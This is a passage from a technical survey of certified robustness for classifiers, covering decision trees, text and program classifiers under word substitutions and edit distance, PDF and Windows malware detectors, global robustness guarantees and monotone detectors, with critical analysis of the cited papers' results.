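The certified error never exceeded the true loss by more than 0.02. On the census data, which had about 2,900 test records, TreeCert raised at most five false alarms at any budget. Most of the certified error therefore reflects real weaknesses in the trees. The wine tree is especially fragile. With a budget of 60, the attacker can raise alcohol by at most 0.12 or lower sugar by at most 0.3, but these changes raise the tree's error by more than half.

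The share of false alarms was somewhat higher among the inputs that TreeCert refused to certify, reaching 8% for houses at budget 40. Calzavara and colleagues consider this unimportant because they want to estimate the overall error. The false alarms would matter more to a bank that sends every uncertified application to a human reviewer.

Enumerating the representative attacks became impractical as the budget grew. On the census data, each additional 20 units of budget roughly tripled the running time, which exceeded 12 hours at a budget of 100. TreeCert finished every reported census analysis within an hour, and its running time depended little on the budget. Attacks on the house data were harder to enumerate, even at small budgets, because the tree used many different thresholds.

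Calzavara and colleagues expect TreeCert to remain precise at budgets too large for enumeration. This is plausible, but the false positive rate rose with the budget on two of the three datasets, and without the exact answer nobody can check how much further it rises at larger budgets.

### Keeping track of preconditions

Many of TreeCert's false alarms occurred because its analysis did not fully record which rules apply. For example, someone in the census data who works 45 hours cannot use the rule that raises working hours, but the bounds on the altered features do not include that rule's precondition. With a budget of 80, the bounds allow eight uses of the rule, which could raise the person's hours to 53. If the tree has a threshold at 50 hours, the analysis may raise a false alarm.

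ML-Cert, the 2022 successor to TreeCert, avoids this by using trace partitioning. It keeps separate descriptions for when a rule can change a feature and when it cannot. Two rules on two features give four descriptions, and for each test input, ML-Cert discards those that do not match the input's values.

Calzavara and colleagues illustrate the need for trace partitioning with the input (5, 11), whose second feature is too large for the second rule to apply, but this example does not need partitioning. The rule can only raise the feature, so the original bounds already keep it above 10, where the tree always predicts +1. More convincingly, for a house-price tree with 256 leaves and a budget of 40, trace partitioning reduced the number of uncertified inputs from 419 to 364. Since both analyses are sound, all 55 newly certified inputs had been false alarms.

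In the main experiments on trees, ML-Cert raised nine false alarms across 16 combinations of dataset and budget. On the census data with a budget of 60, it took 46 minutes, compared with 2.4 hours for enumeration. On the houses data with a budget of 40, it took about 6 minutes, compared with almost 4 hours. Larger trees slowed it only moderately. On the census data with the largest budget, the average time per input rose from 0.64 seconds with 256 leaves to 1.01 seconds with 1,024.

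### How general the method is

Calzavara and colleagues say their method suits attackers written as arbitrary imperative programs, that is, programs made of assignments, conditions and loops. The tools read the attacker from a file of rewriting rules and a budget. The only other attacker in the experiments was an L∞ one, against which intervals worked almost as well as polyhedra for trees. On the house data, intervals left 267 inputs uncertified and took 0.03 seconds per input, while polyhedra left 266 and took 0.23 seconds.

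Other programs could be much harder to analyse precisely. Jeannet and Miné point out that polyhedra can represent neither non-linear constraints nor either-or alternatives. Trace partitioning deals with some alternatives, but not with non-linear constraints. The earlier rule, for example, opens a network connection, adds its bytes to the total and recalculates the average. The first two changes are linear, but the average is a quotient of two variables. Polyhedra could only bound it loosely, so certifying a tree that tests the average might produce many false alarms. The claim of generality is therefore well supported for soundness, but the experiments demonstrate precision only for simple attackers.

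ML-Cert also extends the method to logistic regression, which classifies by a weighted sum of the features, and to neural networks with one hidden layer. Logistic regression was easy to analyse, with one false alarm across all datasets and budgets. Neural networks took longer to analyse. A network trained on census data, with at most 12 hidden neurons, took around 7 hours at a budget of 60, and Calzavara and colleagues found networks with 32 neurons challenging on all three datasets at the largest budgets.

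### Ensembles

Neither TreeCert nor ML-Cert handles tree ensembles. In 2020, Calzavara and colleagues called the extension straightforward engineering that would require translating every tree and adding code to combine the votes. In 2022, they still listed the extension as future work, along with the question of how precise and fast it would be.

The earlier ensemble of three voting trees shows why an interval analysis may be imprecise. The analysis records that each of the first two votes may be wrong, but not that these two errors require different values of the feature, so it raises a false alarm.

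Polyhedra do better in this case. Let x be the altered feature, which lies between 9 and 13, and let v₁ and v₂ be 1 if the first and second tree vote wrongly, and 0 otherwise. The tightest linear upper bounds are v₁ ≤ (13 − x)/3 and v₂ ≤ (x − 9)/3, which add up to v₁ + v₂ ≤ 4/3, so two wrong votes are impossible and the ensemble is safe. But with a hundred trees and dozens of features, such bounds could become too loose to be useful, and the computation that polyhedra require can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Exact verification of ensembles is NP-complete even without rules, so some loss of precision or speed is unavoidable in the worst case.

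The enumeration in *TREANT* gives exact answers for ensembles because it can cut each range at the thresholds of all the trees, but it is practical only when the budget and the number of thresholds are small. The integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues might also give exact answers. It already uses whole-number variables, so a programmer could add a counter for each rule and a budget inequality, though preconditions that depend on intermediate values would complicate the encoding.

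More recent work on verifying ensembles has mostly had other goals. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents XCount, which estimates how many regions of the input space are sensitive to changes in chosen features, such as age or gender. XCount limits a change by the number of thresholds it crosses. This resembles a budget in which every crossing costs 1, but it cannot represent rules with directions, preconditions or different costs. Naik and colleagues also review earlier verifiers of robustness, sensitivity and fairness for ensembles, and describe none that accepts rewriting rules with a shared budget. Such a tool may exist, but it has not become a standard point of comparison.

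Until one does, an evaluator can certify an ensemble against a rule-based attacker by running a distance-based verifier on a box that contains the attack set. In the running example, the bounding box is an L∞ ball of radius 1 around (5, 9), so SILVA could check it directly. If the box had unequal sides, the evaluator would first have to rescale the features and the trees' thresholds. As before, the check can raise false alarms in corners of the box that the attacker cannot reach within its budget.

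## Certifying text, document and program classifiers against transformations

Classifiers for text, documents and programs are often neural networks. To certify one against a list of transformations, an evaluator usually encloses every altered input in a simpler set and bounds the network's output over that set. If the transformations can change the input's length, most such sets don't work, so researchers have turned to randomized smoothing.

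### Replacing words with similar words

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) lets the attacker replace every word in a text, with no limit on the number of replacements. For each position i, the attacker picks one entry from a list S(x, i), which contains the original word and its permitted replacements. A typical review in IMDB, a collection of movie reviews labelled positive or negative, has about 10³¹ variants, too many to enumerate.

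The network reads each word as a vector of numbers, called an embedding. For each position, the analysis finds the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the words on the list. Suppose the list has three words with embeddings (2, 3), (3, 3) and (2, 1). The box then runs from 2 to 3 on the first coordinate and from 1 to 3 on the second. This box over-approximates the list because it also contains points such as (3, 1), which is not the embedding of any word on the list. The analysis then passes the boxes through the network using interval propagation.

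To make the boxes fit better, Jia and colleagues train an extra layer that moves the embeddings before the analysis draws the boxes. Without this layer, they could certify at most 52.2% of the reviews used for tuning. The table shows their results on 1,000 test reviews for a convolutional network, which slides a small window along the text.

| Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under an attack search |
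|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With randomly altered reviews added | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| On interval bounds | 74.2% | 75.0% |

The true accuracy under attack lies between the two columns. The analysis therefore underestimates it by at most 0.8 percentage points for the network trained on interval bounds, but could underestimate it by up to 35 points for the network trained on randomly altered reviews, so these figures don't show how robust the latter is. Training on the bounds lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

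The lists of allowed replacements are a separate source of error. Jia and colleagues allow up to eight replacements per word, taken from an embedding that keeps words with opposite meanings apart, and use a language model to reject replacements that make the sentence much less likely. Each word can change only once. If the attacker could also replace the replacements, small changes of meaning would add up. Jia and colleagues found that chains of similar words connect 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A network robust to unlimited chains would have to treat a good review and a bad one alike. Allowing only one change per word prevents such chains, but the attack set still leaves out typing errors, paraphrases and added or deleted words.

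### Limiting the number of substitutions

Boxes work well when every word can change, but badly when the attacker can change only a few. A box that contains every text with one typing error also contains texts in which every character is wrong. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, use a tighter set for an attacker who can make up to δ substitutions. Let x be the embedding of the original text and p₁, …, p_M the embeddings of all texts that differ from it by one substitution. Their set is the smallest convex set that contains x and every point

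x + δ · (p_m − x).

Suppose a text has three positions, each with embedding 0, and the attacker can change any two of them to 1. The corners of the set are (0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). The set contains (1, 1, 0), which is halfway between two corners, but not (1, 1, 1), because the coordinates add up to at most 2. A neuron that adds the three coordinates ranges from 0 to 2 over this set and from 0 to 3 over the box. The set also contains points that no substitution produces, such as the corner (2, 0, 0). The set is the same kind of relaxation as the triangle with proportional costs in the (6, 8) example. After the network's first layer, the analysis continues with ordinary intervals.

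Huang and colleagues tested the method on short sentences from movie reviews, with up to three typing errors that each replace a character with its neighbour on the keyboard. Each sentence had at most about 1.4 million variants, so they could enumerate them all and compute the exact accuracy under attack. A network trained on the bounds classified 74.2% of unaltered sentences correctly and was correct on every variant of 73.1%. A network trained on attacked sentences withstood an attack search on 74.9%, but enumeration showed that it was correct on every variant of only 25.8%, so the search had missed most of the successful attacks.

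For the network trained on the bounds, the analysis certified nearly as many sentences as enumeration did. It certified far fewer for the other networks, partly because the embeddings of interchangeable symbols can be far apart. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds also widen exponentially from layer to layer, which made them too loose to use on BERT, a much deeper language model. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews against word substitution.

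### Programmable string transformations

Zhang and colleagues designed A3T, a training method for the string transformations described earlier. The user writes a specification that lists the transformations and limits how many times the attacker can use each one.

The analysis with convex sets needs every variant to have the same length as the original, which rules out insertions and deletions. A3T therefore searches through some transformations, including all that change the length, and covers the rest with a convex set. The user decides how to split the specification between the two methods.

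Suppose the attacker can delete one character of "cat" and replace another with its neighbour on the keyboard. A3T first enumerates the possible deletions, which gives four strings: "cat", "at", "ct" and "ca". It then builds a convex set around each string to cover the replacements. For example, deleting "c" and changing "a" to "s" gives "st", which is in the set around "at". A3T then trains the network on the set with the highest bound on the loss.

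On longer texts, the search may keep only the most promising strings, so it can miss the worst one and make the loss too low. The convex sets can include strings the attacker cannot produce, which can make the loss too high. The loss is therefore useful for training but does not give a certificate.

Abstraction also merges the separate limits. When there are several transformations, Zhang and colleagues enlarge the set by the sum of their limits. If the attacker can move one letter forward in the alphabet and one letter back, "cc" can become "bd" but not "bb". The convex set contains both strings because it limits only the total number of changes, which is two.

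Zhang and colleagues evaluated A3T by enumerating every variant of each test input, which gives the exact accuracy under attack. The next table compares ordinary training, training on attacks found with the network's gradients, and A3T with exhaustive search. AG News contains news items on four topics, and SST2 contains sentences from movie reviews.

| Data | Permitted changes | Ordinary training | Training on attacks | A3T |
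|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, characters | Swap up to 2 pairs, replace up to 2 characters | 60.1% | 84.9% | 86.8% |
| SST2, words | Delete up to 2 common words, duplicate up to 2, replace up to 2 with synonyms | 42.4% | 51.0% | 59.8% |
| SST2, characters | Delete 1 character, replace 1 | 25.8% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

Enumerating variants does not loosen the certificate, but it is feasible only when the attacker's changes are limited. On AG News, the attacker could change only the first 30 or 35 characters. Allowing four deletions and one replacement anywhere in a 300-character text would produce over 20 billion variants.

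Zhang and colleagues also trained a network on SST2 characters with abstraction alone, for one swap and one replacement. Its accuracy on unaltered text was 58.8%, compared with 70.2% for A3T with exhaustive search. They describe its accuracy under attack, 47.0%, as much lower than A3T's, but their figures don't support this. A3T reached 35.2% with a gradient-guided search and 48.7% with exhaustive search. The 48.7% may be a misprint for 38.7%, which would match the improvement listed beside it. Loose abstraction clearly reduced accuracy on unaltered text, but it didn't necessarily reduce robustness.

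### Inserting and deleting parts of PDF files

*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) certifies a detector of malicious PDF files. The objects in a PDF, such as its pages and metadata, form a tree. The detector uses 3,514 binary features, each of which records whether a particular path from the root occurs in the file.

Chen and colleagues define the distance between two files as the number of subtrees directly under the root that differ. Replacing the whole pages subtree can change 1,195 features and replacing the whole metadata subtree changes at most four, but each counts as a distance of 1. The distance therefore does not depend on how much the attacker adds to a subtree.

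The insertion and deletion properties are based on this distance. A detector satisfies the insertion property at distance 1 for a malicious file if no insertions within a single subtree make it classify the file as benign. The deletion property is the same, but for deletions. In the rule-based model, the insertion attacker has a budget of 1 and one rule per subtree. Each rule allows any number of insertions in its subtree at cost 1.

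To check the insertion property, the analysis builds 42 boxes for each file, one per possible subtree. Features absent from the chosen subtree can range from 0 to 1, while all others stay fixed. The 3,416 malicious test files therefore require 143,472 boxes. Chen and colleagues bound the network's output with symbolic intervals, which are tighter than ordinary intervals because they track how values depend on the input.

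The table first gives the share of malicious test files that the detector provably classified correctly for every variant the attack set allows, which Chen and colleagues call verified robust accuracy. It then gives the share that the detector still classified correctly under a gradient-based attack limited to the same set.

| Permitted changes | Ordinary training | Trained on one-subtree insertions and deletions | Also trained on insertions anywhere |
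|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions in one subtree | 90.25% / 98.51% | 99.68% / 99.77% | 99.03% / 99.56% |
| Insertions in one subtree | 0% / 0% | 91.86% / 99.97% | 99.00% / 99.91% |
| Deletions in two subtrees | 49.82% / 88.44% | 85.28% / 91.04% | 58.58% / 90.66% |
| Insertions anywhere | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 88.99% / 99.21% |

The zeros for insertions reflect real weaknesses, because the attack succeeded on every file. Elsewhere, the interval analysis may lose between almost zero and 39 percentage points. Robustness also raised the false alarm rate, from 0.07% with ordinary training to 0.56% and 1.89% for the other two detectors.

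Chen and colleagues trained another detector only on insertions anywhere. They certified 99.21% of files against these insertions, but only 91.86% against insertions in one subtree. Insertions anywhere include insertions in one subtree, so at least 99.21% of files must be robust to insertions in one subtree. The analysis, or the way the boxes represent the property, therefore lost at least 7 percentage points.

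The rules also add looseness, because the boxes contain many vectors that do not correspond to working malware. An insertion can add part of a script without the parts it needs, and a deletion can remove the malicious code itself. Chen and colleagues ran gradient-based attacks with no limit on insertions or deletions, and the detectors withstood only 0.62% of the altered vectors on average. After the researchers turned those vectors into real PDFs, the figure rose to 94.25%, because the changes had often broken the malware. These attacks went beyond the certified sets, but they show how much a feature-space attack set can overstate what attackers can do.

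The rules are too narrow in that each property covers either insertions or deletions, so a file certified for both properties may still be vulnerable to a combination of the two. An evolutionary search combines random changes to real files and checks that the results stay malicious. For every file it started from, the search eventually evaded the detector trained on both one-subtree properties, though it had to change up to 475 features, compared with 133 for the ordinary detector.

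### Edit distance for byte sequences

Other malware detectors read a program's bytes directly. Lp distances make little sense for them because inserting one byte at the start shifts all the others. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. It belongs to both attacker models because it is also the length of the shortest path between the sequences when each of these three edits is a rule that counts as one step.

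*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) uses randomized smoothing to certify robustness within an edit distance. It deletes each byte of each copy of the input with probability p, instead of adding Gaussian noise. The certificate covers insertions and substitutions as well as deletions, even though the smoothing only deletes bytes.

Let μ be the probability that a random copy of the original file is classified correctly. If the attacker inserts r bytes, the method deletes them all with probability pʳ, and the copy then has the same distribution as a random copy of the original. A random copy of the altered file is therefore classified correctly with probability at least pʳμ.

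For substitutions, compare the two files with the same positions deleted from each. With probability pʳ, deletion removes all r substituted positions, and the copies are identical. In the worst case, all other copies get the right class for the original and the wrong one for the altered file. The probability of the right class then falls by at most 1 − pʳ, to μ − 1 + pʳ. This lower bound also holds for any mixture of r edits. With two classes and no special preference for either, the prediction is safe while the bound is above one half, which gives a certified radius of

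r = ⌊log(3/2 − μ) / log p⌋.

With p = 0.995 and μ = 0.95, the radius is 119 edits if the attacker can make any kind of edit, 128 if the attacker can only insert bytes, and 459 if the attacker can only delete them.

Huang and colleagues applied the method to MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware. With a deletion probability of 99.5%, its accuracy on unaltered files was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% without smoothing. The median certified radius was 137 bytes, and 91% of files were classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 128 bytes. Certifying each file took on the order of a thousand runs of the network, whereas checking every variant within 128 edits would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs.

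The formula limits the radius to 138 bytes at this deletion rate, even if every copy is classified correctly. More than half the files came within a byte or so of that limit, so a more confident detector would hardly raise the median radius. Deleting 99.9% of bytes raised it to 688 bytes but lowered accuracy to 83.7%. Huang and colleagues also adjusted the threshold for each class to favour malicious files, which raised the median radius for those files to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy.

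Some of the looseness comes from the smoothing proof, which assumes that the network misclassifies every copy in which an inserted byte survives, although it may classify many of them correctly. Huang and colleagues call their bound loose and consider the exact worst case intractable. They do not measure how much larger the true radius is.

### Attackers who can append freely

The edit count is probably the larger problem in malware detection. The median certified radius of 137 bytes was about 0.06% of the file's size. Huang and colleagues defend edit distance as a reasonable proxy for the effort required for attacks that repeatedly make small changes without breaking the program. They also tested a set of hand-written detection rules used in industry and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes each, so an attacker could escape most of those rules with fewer than 128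 edits.

This argument is fair for attackers who alter existing code, but not for those who append data. Appending 100,000 bytes takes little more effort than appending 100, but the edit distance is a thousand times larger. Huang and colleagues tested six published attacks without limiting the number of edits, and four produced files well outside the certified distance. The smoothed detector resisted four of the six attacks better than the ordinary one, but the certificates do not explain why.

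A higher deletion rate cannot solve the problem. To certify r insertions, pʳ must be at least one half, so the method can keep only about 0.69 · n/r of a file's n bytes on average. For a 250,000-byte file and 10,000 appended bytes, the network would have to recognise malware from about 17 random bytes. If the attacker can double the file's length, the network would receive less than one byte on average.

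The method can also count machine instructions instead of bytes, which makes the count more meaningful but still limits how much the attacker can append. A rule that counts appending a block of any size as one edit describes this attacker better. The PDF insertion properties can include such a rule because their features record only whether a path occurs, so the amount of added content does not matter. Monotone malware detectors are another way to handle additions.

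### Recent certificates for text and network traffic

*CERT-ED* (2024) extends random deletion to text classifiers with more than two classes. It deletes tokens (words or parts of words) at a fixed rate. Long texts can usually lose a larger share of their tokens and still be recognisable, so a higher rate could certify them against more edits. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) increases the rate with length, so that above a certain length the classifier always sees about the same number of tokens.

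An attacker who inserts or deletes tokens also changes the deletion rate, which makes the proof harder. AdaptDel checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to a given total, using a lower bound that accounts for the deletion rates before and after the edits. On four text datasets, with the language model RoBERTa, it raised the average certified radius by over 50% compared with earlier methods, while lowering ordinary accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

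Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This number exaggerates the improvement, as volume does for balls. In a text of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, allowing one more substitution multiplies the number of variants by a million or more. An increase of 30 orders of magnitude therefore amounts to only about five extra edits.

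Smoothing certificates have a small chance of being wrong. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) offers a deterministic alternative, LipsLev, which limits how much each character edit can change a network's scores. If an edit can reduce the winning class's lead by at most 1, a lead of 2.5 certifies the prediction against up to two edits. The method works for convolutional networks that add up the results from every window. Inserting a character shifts the text after it, but the sum doesn't depend on the windows' positions, so only the windows near the insertion can change it.

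LipsLev needs only one run of the network, but it is much looser than the best interval results for word substitution. On AG News, it certified 38.80% of inputs against one edit, while an exhaustive check showed that the network was correct on every text within one edit for 62.07%. At two edits, it certified 13.93%, while an attack search found no error on 46.47%. The restriction on the network also lowers ordinary accuracy. On SST2, accuracy fell from 86–89% to 63–67%, though without the restriction no predictions were certified.

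Plain edit distance gives the attacker many more options than a rule for typing errors. In the experiments of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, a text in AG News had up to 85,686 variants within one edit. When Huang, Stanforth and colleagues allowed only replacements by neighbouring keys, they found at most 722. Some edits also change the meaning. As *RS-Del* points out, replacing "likes" with "hates" is a single word substitution, so a certificate for one edit can require the classifier to give the wrong answer on the altered sentence. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance measures only the form of a text and is an imperfect guide to whether its meaning is preserved.

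Deterministic certificates do not yet cover the language models in common use. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) presents edit distance as a principled basis for certifying language models, with LipsLev as one method. But Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that their analysis does not cover transformers, the architecture current language models use. There is no finite limit on how fast a transformer's scores can change as its input changes. Transformers also usually take tokens as input, and changing a single character can change how the text is split into tokens. Random deletion avoids both problems because it uses only the model's outputs.

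The smoothing certificates in Li's study of network intrusion detectors cover small numerical changes to features, not inserted bytes. *RepTC* (2026) tests traffic classifiers against inserted bytes but does not certify them. Every level of insertion lowered accuracy. Training on altered traffic recovered much of the loss but made the classifiers worse on unaltered traffic. More insertion did not always do more damage, so a classifier that passes a test at the highest level may still fail at a lower one. A certificate for up to a given number of insertions would have to cover every smaller number too.

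## Guarantees that hold for every input

Most certificates cover only the inputs that were checked, usually a test set. In *Beyond Robustness* (2022), Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues show that measured robustness can depend heavily on the choice of test set. They evaluate one decision tree on two test sets of ten points each, with the points of one set close to those of the other. The tree's accuracy is 0.9 on both sets, but its robustness is 0.7 on one and only 0.4 on the other, where more points lie near a threshold.

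Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* that malware changes over time and that attackers can write samples unlike any in the test set. A stronger guarantee would cover every possible input, but whether a useful classifier can have one depends on the attacker model.

### Distance balls and the need to abstain

If a classifier gives the same label to any two inputs within distance r of each other, it must give every input the same label. A straight line between any two inputs a and b can be divided into steps no longer than r. The label cannot change at any step, so a and b have the same label. This holds for any positive r, because a smaller r only requires more steps.

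Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove this result for real-valued features and extend it to categorical ones, where each step changes one feature. Their example is a one-feature classifier whose label switches at about 0.6946. The nearest training point is 0.7, so a check of the training data would find every point safe for any radius below about 0.0054, but an input at the switching point has no safe radius.

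The proof rules out a guarantee for every input, but a certificate for the input 0.7 is still valid, so Izza and Marques-Silva go too far in concluding that robustness cannot be certified. The proof also assumes that every feature vector is a possible input. If real inputs formed clusters more than r apart, the walk would have to cross vectors that never occur, and a classifier could label the clusters differently and still be robust at every real input. Evaluators rarely know enough about future inputs to rely on such gaps.

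The argument also fails for a classifier that sometimes declines to answer. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) requires any two inputs within distance r to get the same label unless the classifier abstains on at least one of them. A walk between two classes then has to cross a band at least r wide where the classifier gives no label.

Their network uses a Lipschitz bound to decide when to abstain. Let yᵢ be the score of class i, which changes by at most Kᵢ per unit of distance. To make sure that no rival can overtake the leading class j within distance ε, the network answers only if

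yⱼ > yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε for every rival i.

With scores of 5 and 3 and a Lipschitz constant of K = 2 for both classes, the classifier returns a label at ε = 0.4, because 3 + (2 + 2) × 0.4 = 4.6, which is less than 5. At ε = 0.6 the sum is 5.4, so it abstains. Setting ε = r/2 guarantees that any two inputs within distance r of each other get the same label if the classifier labels both. If their labels differed, their midpoint would be within r/2 of both and would need both labels, which is impossible.

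A network that always abstains satisfies the guarantee, so a network's usefulness still has to be measured on a test set. On handwritten digits, Leino and colleagues report correct, certified answers for 63% of test images at an L2 radius of 1.58. Cullen and colleagues note that methods of this kind can be ten times faster than randomized smoothing but support fewer architectures and often certify smaller radii.

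Other definitions exempt inputs on which the network has low confidence. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) computes the lowest confidence above which no permitted change alters any input's label. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) reports that confidence-based requirements can fail even for networks that seem secure. Its definition requires only that two nearby inputs get the same label when the network is confident about both, which amounts to letting the network abstain whenever its confidence is low. Its method handles networks with up to 500 ReLU neurons, compared with 15 for the previous best, but image classifiers are far larger.

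### Attacks that run one way

Many rule-based attackers cannot undo their changes. Suppose an attacker can add features to an Android app but cannot remove any, and a detector flags every app that asks for permission to send text messages. The attacker cannot remove that permission, so a flagged app stays flagged whatever the attacker adds. The detector is crude, but it is robust on every app without giving them all the same label or abstaining.

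Whether a detector can meet a guarantee for every input without giving every app the same label depends on how the attacker can change an app and which mistakes the guarantee covers. Here the attacker can only add features, and the guarantee requires flagged apps to stay flagged but allows unflagged apps to become flagged. If unflagged apps also had to stay unflagged, the detector would have to give every app the same label, because an attacker can build any app by adding features to an empty one. If the attacker could also remove features, they could turn a flagged app into any other app, so the detector would have to flag everything.

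If the attacker's budget allows each rule to be applied once, a detector is robust on every input exactly when no single permitted step turns a flagged input into an unflagged one. The guarantee then holds for any number of steps, because it also covers every intermediate input. Rule costs and budgets can still decide whether a particular test input is safe.

One-way rules do not always allow a useful classifier. In the earlier census example, a person who works at most 40 hours a week can claim an extra hour. If the evaluator worries only about people who falsely appear to have a high income, a classifier that is robust on every input could not let extra hours change a "low" prediction to "high", at least up to 41 hours. It would therefore have to ignore real evidence about income. One-way rules suit malware detection better, because adding harmless code to a malicious program doesn't make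 it less malicious.

### Monotone malware detectors

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) formulates this kind of guarantee for Windows programs. Let M be the set of transformations available to the attacker. P ≤ₘ P′ means that some sequence of these transformations turns program P into program P′. This relation is a preorder, meaning that P ≤ₘ P always holds, and that P ≤ₘ P′ and P′ ≤ₘ P″ together imply P ≤ₘ P″.

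The detector turns a program into a feature vector φ(P), computes a score f(φ(P)), and flags the program if the score is at least τ. It is robust if, whenever P ≤ₘ P′,

f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

Two conditions are enough to ensure this:

- The feature map respects the order. If P ≤ₘ P′, every feature of P′ is at least as high as the same feature of P.
- The classifier is monotone, so its score never falls when a feature value rises.

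To prove this, suppose the detector flags P and the attacker turns P into P′. No feature value decreases, so φ(P) ≤ φ(P′). Because f is monotone, f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)) ≥ τ, so the detector also flags P′. The proof does not require a test set, a distance or a limit on the number of transformations.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that every robust detector consists of a monotone classifier applied to suitably processed features. This follows almost immediately, because the detector's own score can serve as the only feature, and a classifier that returns its only feature unchanged is monotone.

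The same construction works for any detector, robust or not, but it gives a certificate only if no attack can lower the new feature. The definition of robustness does not ensure this. With a threshold of τ = 0.5, an attack that lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6 doesn't change the decision, but the published proof assumes that such a drop cannot happen. Using the decision itself as the feature, with 1 for "malicious" and 0 for "harmless", fixes the proof, because no attack on a robust detector can change a 1 to a 0. But defining this feature requires already having a robust detector, so the converse doesn't help find one.

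Finding features that respect the order is the harder task in practice. EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features for Windows programs, includes the frequency of each character in a program's readable text. Attackers cannot easily remove text, but they can lower a character's frequency by adding other characters. If 20 of 100 characters are the letter "e", adding 100 characters other than "e" lowers its share from 20% to 10%.

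Gimenez and colleagues therefore chose 40 features that are hard to lower without the source code, such as the number of sections in the file and the number of imported functions. They trained detectors on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless programs, and measured detection on 55,000 malicious and 4,611 harmless ones. To measure robustness, they ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that the detector had caught, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack.

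In the table, robustness is the share of those programs for which every attack failed. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random malicious program a higher score than a random harmless one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Detector | AUC: hand-picked features | AUC: EMBER | Robustness: hand-picked features | Robustness: EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 91.6% | 100% | 82.0% |
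| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 87.4% | 100% | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 92.7% | 100% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 96.2% | 98.5% | 81.0% |

With the hand-picked features, the monotone network withstood every attack, as proven, but its AUC was only 69.0%. The ordinary network also withstood every attack, with an AUC of 89.9%, and the random forest failed on just three of the 200 programs. The experiment therefore shows that the certified network had a lower AUC, but it doesn't demonstrate the certificate's benefit, which is protection against attacks that nobody ran. That protection requires that attackers cannot lower any of the 40 features, but a malware author with the source code can, for example, remove imported functions.

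With EMBER features, the monotone network withstood fewer attacks than the ordinary one. Its score still never falls when a feature rises, but attackers can lower these features, which can reduce the score.

### Learning which features an attacker can lower

Choosing features by hand requires an expert. ERDALT, a method by Gimenez and colleagues, instead learns from examples of attacks. It puts a linear layer L in front of a monotone network. For each example, it computes the perturbation vector δ by subtracting the original program's features from the attacked program's. Training penalises L whenever any of its outputs on δ is negative.

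Suppose an attacker replaces a call to CreateFile with an equivalent call to CreateFileEx. The count of CreateFile calls falls by 1 and the count of CreateFileEx calls rises by 1, but the sum of the two counts stays the same. L can therefore give the monotone network this sum instead of the separate counts.

Because L is linear, a sequence of transformations with perturbation vectors δ₁, …, δₙ changes L's output by L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ). If no term has a negative component, the attacker cannot lower any input to the monotone network, so by the earlier proof the detector is robust to any mixture of these transformations, repeated any number of times.

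This proof requires a complete list of perturbation vectors and an L that satisfies the condition exactly, but training only discourages violations. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT empirically robust rather than certified. It has no built-in protection against a transformation whose effects differ from those in its examples.

Given 1,033 attack examples and EMBER features, ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0% and withstood the attacks on 96.0% of programs. The linear layer without the monotone constraint gave 91.0%, and the constraint without the layer gave 71.5%. A simpler method discarded every feature whose value fell in any of the examples and trained an ordinary random forest on the rest. It did better on both measures, with an AUC of 95.2% and a robustness of 100%. That forest has no proof of robustness either, because it is not monotone.

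### Reducing the price of monotonicity

Monotone malware detectors are older than this theory. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer and colleagues trained one on over a million programs. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 62% of malware in a test that respected the order in which programs appeared, about 13% less than an unrestricted classifier. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018), Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues applied the same idea to logs of a program's behaviour. Each new line in the log can raise the score but not lower it, so a program cannot reverse a detection by doing harmless things later.

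Microsoft explains that monotone models use only malicious features as evidence, so an attacker has to remove some to evade them. These models also detect less malware because they cannot count any feature as a sign that a program is harmless. Chen and colleagues, who studied PDF malware, call monotonicity a very strong property because every insertion makes a harmless file look more suspicious. They required only that malicious files stay detected, but could verify this only for the files they checked.

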